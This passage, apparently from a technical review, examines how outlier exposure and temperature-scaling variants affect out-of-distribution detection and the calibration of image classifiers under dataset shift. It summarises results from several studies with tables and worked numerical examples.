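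These comparisons all measure detection, and better detection does not guarantee better calibration. On Tiny ImageNet, AUROC rose from 64.9% to 92.2%, the largest gain of the four datasets, but RMS calibration error fell by the smallest proportion. The calibration experiment covered only images. Outlier exposure greatly improved detection for three text classifiers, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not report calibration errors for them.

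Researchers can no longer repeat the original experiment with an official copy of its main outlier set, 80 Million Tiny Images. Its creators withdrew it in 2020 because it contained offensive pictures and derogatory labels. Later work often uses a cleaned set of 300,000 pictures instead. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses it for its CIFAR experiments, and PyTorch-OOD's example code for *Outlier Exposure* trains on a set of the same size called TinyImages300k. Since 50,000 pictures were nearly enough in the original study, the smaller size is unlikely to matter much, though the different selection of pictures might.

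### Outliers that resemble the classes

Outlier exposure helped least when the test outliers were similar to the classifier's own classes. The CIFAR-100 classifier's average AUROC rose from 73.1% to 87.9%, but for CIFAR-10 images it rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%, and the AUPR fell from 34.3% to 32.6%. Both datasets contain small photographs of animals and vehicles, but their classes differ. Similarly, a classifier trained on 365 kinds of scene improved its average AUROC from 66.5% to 90.6%, but only from 61.5% to 63.1% for images of 69 other kinds of scene.

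The published results don break down calibration error by type of outlier, so the effect on close outliers is unknown. Calibration on them could improve somewhat even if AUROC didn't change, because the network could lower its confidence on ordinary images and outliers alike. But lowering it much would make the network underconfident on ordinary images, and the temperature fitted afterwards would raise confidence on both again. The average fall in RMS calibration error on CIFAR-100, from 14.7% to 8.2%, probably comes mostly from outliers that are easy to distinguish from the CIFAR-100 classes.

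Outliers from a similar dataset can be easier to detect than this. In the opposite test, with a CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-100 images as outliers, exposure raised the AUROC from 87.9% to 93.3%. This may be partly because ten classes cover a narrower range of images than a hundred, so outliers are less likely to resemble them.

The rule that every answer on an outlier is wrong is also harder to justify for close outliers. CIFAR-10 has a class for trucks, and CIFAR-100 has one for pickup trucks. The mixed test counts "truck" as a mistake on a photograph of a pickup, and outlier exposure trains the network to give "frog" the same probability as "truck", though many users would prefer a confident "truck".

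*AOE* (2026) makes a related objection to the uniform target. Training towards a uniform output removes the differences between an outlier's class scores, which show how the outlier relates to the known classes. According to the paper's analysis, shrinking these differences moderately makes outliers easier to separate from ordinary images, but shrinking them too far has the opposite effect. The paper compares this shrinking to temperature scaling. A uniform target corresponds to an infinite temperature, but the best temperature is finite under the conditions of the paper's theorem. The proposed method therefore replaces the uniform labels with labels that keep some of the differences between classes, and adjusts their temperature during training.

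The argument concerns detection, whereas calibration on the mixture favors the uniform target. If every answer on an outlier counts as wrong, any confidence above 1/k adds to the error, and 1/k is the lowest confidence a softmax over k classes can give its top class. Labels that keep some of the differences may therefore be better or worse than uniform ones, depending on whether the user wants to detect a pickup truck or to know how far to trust the label "truck".

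### Ordinary mistakes become harder to spot

A hospital that sends uncertain diagnoses to a doctor wants to catch ordinary mistakes as well as unfamiliar diseases. Zhu and colleagues tested whether exposure helps with this, using three kinds of network, λ = 0.5 and test sets without any outliers. They measured the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one:

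| Data | Network | Ordinary training | With exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 93.1% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 84.9% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 88.5% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 86.2% | 84.3% |

Two of the networks lost a negligible amount on CIFAR-10, but all three lost between one and two points, or slightly more, on CIFAR-100. When the CIFAR-100 Wide ResNet answered only its most confident cases, its error rate, averaged over all possible cut-offs, rose from 4.7% to 5.8%. A Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 got much better at detecting outliers, with its AUROC rising from 92.3% to 98.6%.

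The ideal solution suggests one reason. Suppose an image of a cat in an unusual setting is as likely to appear among outliers as among ordinary images. With ten classes and a true class probability of 0.95, its ideal confidence is 0.667. A typical animal photograph that has a 0.70 probability of being a cat, and looks nothing like an outlier, gets 0.70. The network therefore ranks the first prediction below the second, even though the first is right more often among ordinary images. This ranking is correct on a mixture with one outlier for every two ordinary images, because there the first prediction is right only 63% of the time. Outlier exposure makes confidence reflect uncertainty about both the class and whether the image is an outlier, and the second uncertainty is just noise on test sets without outliers.

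Zhu and colleagues explain the result by how the network arranges images internally. Exposure packs the images of each class closely together, which leaves room for outliers in between. A misclassified image is an ordinary image, not an outlier, so it gets packed in with the wrong class and is hard to tell from the images that belong there. They compare the effect to that of label smoothing, which trains a network on slightly softened labels.

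Their alternative, OpenMix, adds an extra class for outliers and trains on blends of ordinary images and outliers. A blend of 60% cat photograph and 40% outlier is labelled 60% cat and 40% outlier, so the network is trained to give intermediate probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the Wide ResNet's score for spotting its mistakes rose to 94.8%, but its AUROC for outliers was 96.9%, compared with 98.6% for plain outlier exposure. Both parts were needed for the full improvement. With a ResNet-110, the full method raised the score for spotting mistakes from 90.1% to 92.1%. The extra class alone raised it to 91.2%, while blending with uniform labels for the outlier part lowered it to 87.1%.

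These scores depend only on the order of the confidences, so they don't measure calibration. Temperature scaling can correct average underconfidence after exposure, but it can do little to restore the lost order.

### Accuracy and calibration on ordinary images

Outlier exposure lowers a network's confidence in its correct answers on ordinary images, as Zhu and colleagues observed during training on CIFAR-10. Under the ideal solution, mean confidence would fall by 2.8 points if a tenth of the ordinary images were as typical of the outliers as of the classes and their confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.667. This might improve calibration in an overconfident network, but in one that was already calibrated it creates an error that refitting the temperature can correct only on average.

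Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to prevent this during training. They add a term that penalises the squared difference between the network's mean confidence on labelled images and its training accuracy. They also replace the penalty on outliers with the sum of the absolute differences between each probability and 1/k. Testing the terms one at a time gave these accuracies on ordinary test images:

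| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.7% | 75.7% |
| With the outlier term | 92.7% | 71.3% |
| With both terms | 93.9% | 73.1% |

The outlier term alone caused a drop of 4.4 points on CIFAR-100, and the confidence term recovered less than half of that. Hendrycks and colleagues saw a drop of only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 with their version of the penalty. The size of the drop therefore seems to depend heavily on the form and strength of the penalty, and people who use outlier exposure should measure it on their own data.

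In theory, outlier exposure need not reduce accuracy. The ideal solution adds the same amount, (1 − w)/k, to the probability of every class, so the most probable class stays the same unless w is zero. Accuracy falls because real networks only approximate this solution, and when the output is nearly uniform, a small error in one logit can change the predicted class.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that training with both terms gave a lower ECE than ordinary training on CIFAR-100 and on a set of movie reviews, measured on 1,000 ordinary test examples per dataset. The confidence term was designed to improve calibration and may account for the whole improvement, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of outlier exposure alone. The confidence term's target is also not quite right, because training accuracy is usually higher than test accuracy.

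Outlier exposure may harm performance more on shifted data than on clean data. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without exposure and found that exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images of the same classes. They attribute the drop to the training objective, which teaches the network to be uncertain about a very wide range of inputs. For example, a drawing of a cat could be closer to the pictures in the outlier set than to the photographs of cats in the training data. Low confidence would be reasonable if the network couldn't recognise the drawing, and might even reduce the overconfidence that other networks show on shifted data, but a correct answer would be more useful to the user.

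Li and colleagues also confirm that outlier exposure improves detection on most of their tests with new classes. The exception was MNIST, probably in part because handwritten digits differ so much from the natural images in other benchmarks. This difference can't be the whole explanation, since Hendrycks and colleagues had seen the AUPR on MNIST rise from 94.2% to 97.0% in a preliminary test, and their largest calibration gain was on another set of digits.

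OpenMix improved performance on shifted images compared with ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The average accuracy of a ResNet-110 rose from 72.3% to 82.0%, and its score for detecting its own mistakes rose from 79.9% to 85.0%. Training on outliers therefore doesn't have to harm performance on shifted data. OpenMix's blended images may help as other data augmentation does, because they contain altered versions of the network's own classes, while plain exposure adds only altered or unfamiliar examples that the network is trained not to recognise.

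## Fitting the temperature with shifted or outlying data

Retraining a network on outliers requires access to its weights and can lower its accuracy. Leaving the network alone and changing how the temperature T is set takes less computation. Experimenters can add unusual data to the calibration set, let T vary from one input to the next, or do both.

| Method | What it needs besides the usual calibration set | Temperature |
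|---|---|---|
| Noise on the calibration images | Nothing | The same for every input |
| Prediction from several domains | Labelled images from several sources | Different for each input |
| Density-aware calibration | The training images and the network's hidden layers | Different for each input |
| Energy-based scaling | Outliers | Different for each input |
| Outliers in the calibration set | Outliers | The same for every input |

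### Adding noise to the calibration images

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, make ten copies of the calibration set and add Gaussian noise to every pixel, in a different amount for each copy. A search routine picks the amounts so that accuracy falls in equal steps from its usual level to 1/k, the accuracy of guessing among k classes. The images keep their true labels, so the usual fit works unchanged. Nobody knows in advance what kind of shift a classifier will meet, but they argue that real shifts combine many random changes, which Gaussian noise can approximate.

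The two-class classifier's top logit always leads by 3, and its accuracy on clean images is 80%. If noise lowers the accuracy but doesn't change the lead, and accuracy over the ten copies falls from 80% to 50% with an average of 65%, the fit gives T = 3/ln(0.65/0.35) = 4.85 instead of 2.16. Every answer then gets a confidence of 0.65, which is 15 points too low on clean images and 15 points too high on the noisiest ones.

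The researchers tested 11 networks on distortions that they had not used in calibration, such as rotation and zoom for CIFAR-10 and blur and fog for ImageNet. The table shows the average ECE for six of the networks:

| Network | No scaling | T from clean images | T from noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 32.3% | 15.8% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 13.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 13.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
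| ImageNet, VGG19 | 5.7% | 4.5% | 9.3% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNetB7 | 9.2% | 13.5% | 7.4% |
| ImageNet, MobileNetv2 | 6.3% | 14.3% | 9.9% |

The noisy images gave a better temperature than the clean ones for nine of the 11 networks, although the paper's caption reports an improvement for all of them. VGG19 on ImageNet did much worse with the noisy images, probably because the calibration noise was harsher than many of the test distortions. Even at full strength, the ImageNet test distortions left accuracy between 6% and 57%, while the noisiest calibration copy reduced it to about 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, where the gains were largest, most test distortions also increased until accuracy fell to chance.

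The researchers pooled the images from all ten strengths of each distortion before computing the ECE, which also makes a single high temperature look better than it is, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the two-class example, pooling images with the same ten accuracies gives a confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 65%, so the ECE is zero. When the error is measured separately at each strength, it averages 8.3 points. With T = 2.16, the error is 15 points whether or not the images are pooled, because the classifier is never underconfident.

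This cancellation does not affect the Brier score, which improved for all four CIFAR-10 networks (for example, from 0.603 to 0.565 for VGG19) but changed by less than 0.02 in either direction for the ImageNet networks.

The higher temperature harms calibration on clean data. On clean ImageNet images, the ECE was about as high as without scaling. Isotonic regression fitted on the same noisy images didn't have this problem. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues suspect that a single temperature is not enough for both clean and heavily distorted images, whereas isotonic regression can correct high and low confidences by different amounts. But isotonic regression can change predictions, and with a small calibration set it lowered accuracy substantially.

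They also tried fitting the temperature to images with more realistic effects instead of Gaussian noise, using four effects that included blur and spatter. For the CIFAR-10 VGG19, this gave an ECE of 10.2%, better than the 15.8% from clean images but worse than the 5.3% from noise. They conclude that the noise represents shifts in general. The noise may also have worked better because they had tuned it to lower accuracy to the level of guessing, as the test distortions did.

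### Predicting the temperature from several domains

In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) fitted one temperature to a mixture of 76 versions of the ImageNet validation images, one clean and 75 corrupted. Calibration was good on the mixture but much worse on many of the individual versions. Their motivating example is a diagnostic model that must give reliable confidence at each of 20 hospitals and at a 21st that joins later.

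The method first fits a separate temperature for each hospital, using labelled images from that hospital. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the hospital's temperature from each image's embedding in the network's last hidden layer. The regression assigns a temperature to a new image from its embedding alone, so the image's hospital doesn't need to be known. If the fitted temperature is T = 1.5 for one hospital and T = 4 for another, a new image that resembles the second hospital's images should get a temperature near 4.

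The table shows the average ECE of a ResNet-50 on domains that played no part in calibration:

| Data | No scaling | One temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted ImageNet photographs | 6.9% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Microscope images of cells | 26.2% | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| Landmark photographs | 11.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% |

The single temperature was fitted on the same mixture of domains, so the further improvement comes from letting T vary. More flexible regression methods barely outperformed linear regression.

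The ImageNet test is fairly easy because the calibration data contained the mildest and strongest corruptions, and the test data contained the three levels in between. The cell images are a harder test, with four laboratory experiments for calibration and 14 others for testing, and the method improved calibration the most there. It improved calibration the least on landmarks, where mean confidence still differed from accuracy by an average of 8.1 points across domains, compared with 9.4 points for the single temperature.

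Yu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned correction can be from the best one in a new domain. The bound is small if the correction works well in the known domains and the new domain resembles a mixture of them, so it is little help for a scanner unlike any of the others. The regression formula also allows zero or negative temperatures, which are useless, and an unusual embedding could in principle produce one.

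Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, consider it highly impractical to require data from several domains that reliably cover future shifts. This is true for someone with data from one clinic, but a network of hospitals may already have the data the method needs.

### Using the distance from the training images

Density-aware calibration needs no shifted data. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, start from the idea that a network is less reliable on images unlike those it learned from. They measure how unusual an image is at several layers of the network. At each layer, they compute the distance between the image's features and those of the training images, and keep the distance to the k-th nearest one. Here k is a number of neighbours, such as 50 for CIFAR-10. The temperature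 is

T(x) = w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + w_L s_L

where s₁ to s_L are the distances at the L layers. The weights w₁ to w_L can't be negative, so a greater distance never lowers the temperature. The researchers choose the weights that minimise the Brier score on the ordinary calibration set, and then apply temperature scaling or another correction to the result.

Suppose there is one layer, with w₀ = 1 and w₁ = 2. A sharp image at a distance of 0.3 gets T = 1.6, and a blurred one at a distance of 0.9 gets T = 2.8. If the top logit leads by 3 for both images, a single temperature would give them the same confidence, but these two temperatures give 0.87 for the sharp image and 0.74 for the blurred one.

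The next table gives the ECE averaged over clean images and five strengths of corruption. The researchers computed the ECE separately for each corruption and strength, which avoids the cancellation in the earlier study.

| Network | No scaling | Temperature scaling | With density-aware calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 19.3% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 34.4% | 11.5% | 6.5% |
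| ImageNet, DenseNet169 | 13.3% | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, Xception | 30.5% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 3.8% | 4.2% | 3.8% |

Adding density-aware calibration to temperature scaling lowered the error for all 12 networks, though by no more than 0.03 points for two. The Vision Transformer (ViT-B) was about as well calibrated with no correction. The method made little difference on clean images. It made outliers slightly easier to detect. In a test with objects from outside the ImageNet classes, the AUROC for DenseNet169 rose from 84.9% to 85.5%.

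The fit gave most of the weight to a few hidden layers and never to the logits. This supports the view that earlier layers contain information about reliability that the logits lack. Using every layer did not necessarily help, apparently because of overfitting. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the layers can be difficult in deep networks.

The method extrapolates from clean images. It estimates how quickly their error rate rises with distance, then applies the same relationship at distances that the calibration set may hardly contain. If distance barely predicts errors among the clean images, the fit is unlikely to give distance much weight.

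Making the temperature depend on distance also can't prevent near-certain predictions far from the training data. The features are normalised, and two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the temperature has an upper limit. With a bounded temperature, the confidence of the ReLU networks in Hein and colleagues' theorem still approaches 1 as one scales up an input, but more slowly.

### Using the energy of the logits

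Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, set the temperature for each input from a quantity called the energy:

F(x) = −ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

The energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which does not affect the softmax probabilities. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 2, 0 and −2, but their energies are −4.14 and −2.14. Kim and Kwon found that, in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, energy was better than confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones and CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers.

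Training with the NLL pushes the true class's logit up and the others down. The upward and downward pushes are equal in total, so the NLL doesn't act directly on the logits' overall level. Whether that level is informative has to be checked by experiment for each network.

The method fits one bell curve, P₁, to the energies of the calibration images that the network classifies correctly. It fits another, P₂, to the energies of its mistakes together with a set of outliers. If T₀ is the ordinary fitted temperature, the new one is

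T(x) = T₀ − θ₁P₁(F(x)) + θ₂P₂(F(x))

When θ₁ and θ₂ are positive, an energy typical of correct answers lowers the temperature and an energy typical of mistakes and outliers raises it. Fitting sets both parameters to minimise a squared error over the calibration images and the outliers.

The formula barely corrects the temperature for extreme inputs. Each correction is a bell curve, which is close to zero far from its centre, so an input whose energy is far from both centres gets a temperature close to T₀. This happens with the scaled-up noise that produces near-certain confidence, because its logits, and therefore its energy, are very large in magnitude.

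### The label an outlier gets

Fitting the temperature requires a target for every example, but an outlier has no correct class. The energy-based method sets an outlier's target to zero for every class. A softmax can't output all zeros, but the target is still usable with squared error because the penalty is p₁² + … + pₖ², which is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. A target of 1/k for each class would lead to the same fit, since it only subtracts the constant 1/k from the penalty.

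To fit ordinary temperature scaling, Roschewitz and colleagues label each outlier with the uniform distribution, 1/k for every class, and minimise the cross-entropy over calibration images and outliers together (described in their appendix). Each outlier therefore adds the same penalty as in outlier exposure, but the fit changes only the temperature T.

An outlier with this label cannot lower the fitted temperature. The slope of the NLL with respect to 1/T is the expected logit minus the logit of the true class for an ordinary image, or minus the average of all k logits for an outlier. The softmax gives more weight to higher logits, so the expected logit is never below the average, and every outlier either pushes T up or, if its logits are all equal, has no effect.

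The size of the push depends on the outlier's logits. Take the two-class example again, and add one outlier for every ten calibration images:

| Lead of the top logit on outliers | Fitted T | Confidence on ordinary images (80% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers added | 2.16 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2.45 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 0.73 |

The effect is stronger with more classes, because the uniform label then assigns less probability to the top class. In a ten-class classifier whose top logit leads all the others by the same amount on every input, the same proportion of outliers would lower a confidence of 0.80 to (0.80 + 0.1 × 0.1)/1.1 = 0.74.

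Heavily noised calibration images have much the same effect as outliers with uniform labels. When accuracy has fallen to chance, an image's true label is unrelated to which logit is highest. If the classes are also equally common, the true class's logit is on average the mean of all k logits.

### A comparison on natural shifts

Most of these methods had proved themselves mainly on artificial corruptions. Roschewitz and colleagues compared several of them on eight tasks with shifts that occur in practice:

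| Task | Classes | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Living17, photographs | 17 | Different subgroups within each class |
| Entity30, photographs | 30 | Different subgroups within each class |
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras | 182 | New locations |
| DomainNet, photographs | 345 | Clip art, infographics, paintings and drawings |
| EMBED, mammograms | 4 | Mostly other scanners |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | Another collection, with other scanners and patients |
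| Retina photographs | 5 | Other countries and equipment |
| Camelyon, tissue slides | 2 | Other hospitals, with different staining |

The researchers trained 420 models. For each task, they used six architectures with random starting weights and four large pretrained image encoders, plus a biomedical encoder for the four medical tasks. They trained every combination with five loss functions. They then applied up to ten corrections to each model and measured the ECE and the Brier score on ordinary and shifted test data.

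The energy-based method uses outliers and most others don't, so comparing them directly would be unfair. The researchers therefore also gave outliers to temperature scaling and two versions of isotonic regression, and ran the energy-based method without any. The outliers were always photographs of textures, even for mammograms and tissue slides. There was one outlier for every ten calibration images.

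For single models, the corrections fitted with outliers gave the best calibration on shifted data, by both measures and on all eight tasks. Plain temperature scaling with outliers was the most consistent and did at least as well as the energy-based method. For models trained from random weights, ECE differed significantly between corrections fitted with outliers and those fitted without, but not among the corrections that used outliers. The benefit of the energy-based method therefore seems to come mainly from its outliers rather than the energy.

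Density-aware calibration helped substantially on mammograms, made little difference on Living17, Entity30 and chest X-rays, and made some corrections worse on tissue slides. In earlier results on corrupted photographs, however, it had improved temperature scaling for every network. A new scanner or stain may change the distances the method uses without causing mistakes at the rate that the clean images suggest.

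Roschewitz and colleagues tried several proportions of outliers and found that 10% usually gave a good compromise between ordinary and shifted data. The best proportion varied between datasets, however, and someone without labelled shifted data can't repeat the comparison to find it. The shifted test sets contained only the classifier's own classes, so the results show that outliers in the calibration set help with a new scanner, but they don't measure calibration on patients with a disease outside those classes.

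### Why textures might help with mammograms

The simplest explanation is that the textures raise the temperature. Networks are usually overconfident on shifted data, so a higher temperature brings confidence closer to accuracy, whatever made it higher. In the two-class example, if accuracy falls to 60% on an older scanner and the lead stays at 3, raising T from 2.16 to 2.45 reduces the calibration error from 20 points to 17. Raising T to 3.1 would reduce it to about 13 points.

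If this is right, the subject of the outliers should matter little, and in practice it mattered little. Roschewitz and colleagues found that textures helped in every case, even though their embeddings were much closer to those of the test images for some tasks than for others.

A higher temperature should also make the classifier underconfident on ordinary data. In the example, T = 3.1 lowers confidence on ordinary data to 0.73, although 80% of the answers are right. The study found such a trade-off on five of the eight tasks: Living17, Entity30, retina photographs, chest X-rays and tissue slides. The corrections with outliers had much lower errors on shifted data but sometimes substantially higher errors on ordinary data.

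The other three tasks show the trade-off less clearly, which weakens the explanation but doesn't refute it. The ordinary fit minimises the NLL, not the ECE, so a somewhat higher temperature can leave the ECE unchanged or even reduce it.

A direct test would be to multiply the ordinary temperature by a fixed factor, such as 1.2, and see whether this works as well as adding textures. Textures could have an advantage because they raise the temperature most for networks with large logits on unfamiliar images, and these networks may also be the most overconfident on shifted images.

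Either way, the result is still a single temperature, applied equally to images from the old scanner and the new one. It would also worsen calibration if the shift made the classifier underconfident. Someone choosing this method accepts somewhat worse calibration now to guard against a shift that may not come.

### Training losses that lower confidence

Two of the study's training methods also discourage high confidence. With four classes and the study's label smoothing setting of 0.05, the training target is 0.9625 for the true class and 0.0125 for each of the others. Entropy regularisation rewards more evenly spread probabilities.

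Roschewitz and colleagues found that combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the best calibration on shifted data when they applied no correction afterwards. Among models trained from random weights, the combination had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, it halved the ECE of ordinary training. Neither method was as consistent alone.

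These uncorrected models did not differ significantly on shifted data from models corrected with outliers. This also fits the idea that the benefit comes from lower confidence, though training could have other effects. After correction, the choice of training loss made no consistent difference, so someone who plans to fit a temperature anyway has little reason to change it.

### Pretrained models and ensembles

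Models that started from pretrained encoders were better calibrated on shifted data than models trained from random weights, with every correction tested. The same Vision Transformer architecture did better with pretrained weights than with random ones, so size doesn't explain the difference. Among models trained from random weights, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues had found that the amount of pretraining data hardly affected calibration on clean ImageNet images, but they didn't compare pretrained models with models trained from random weights.

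Temperature scaling with outliers still gave the pretrained models the best average calibration across ordinary and shifted data on six of the eight tasks.

For ensembles, the advice is instead to fit without outliers. Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the probabilities of three models at a time and found that fitting with outliers often made the ensemble's calibration worse. On retina photographs, mammograms and tissue slides, calibration worsened even for shifted data, and it worsened more for ordinary data.

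Averaging the predictions of an ensemble's members already lowers confidence. Suppose three models give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 in a choice between cat and dog. Their confidences are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.83, but the averaged prediction is cat with a confidence of 0.70. An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the mean confidence of its members, while its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. An ensemble of calibrated models therefore tends to be underconfident on ordinary data, and raising each member's temperature makes this worse.

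The same reasoning explains why the order of the steps matters. Fitting a temperature to each model before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data. Averaging first and then fitting one temperature to the result often gave better calibration on ordinary data, because that fit corrects the underconfidence. The reasoning doesn't explain why outliers also did harm when fitting came after averaging, since the ordinary fit would already have removed the underconfidence.

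Ensembles were better calibrated than single models on shifted data with every correction tested, but they required training and running three networks instead of one. Ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained models, each with a temperature fitted only on ordinary images, gave the study's best results on both ordinary and shifted data.
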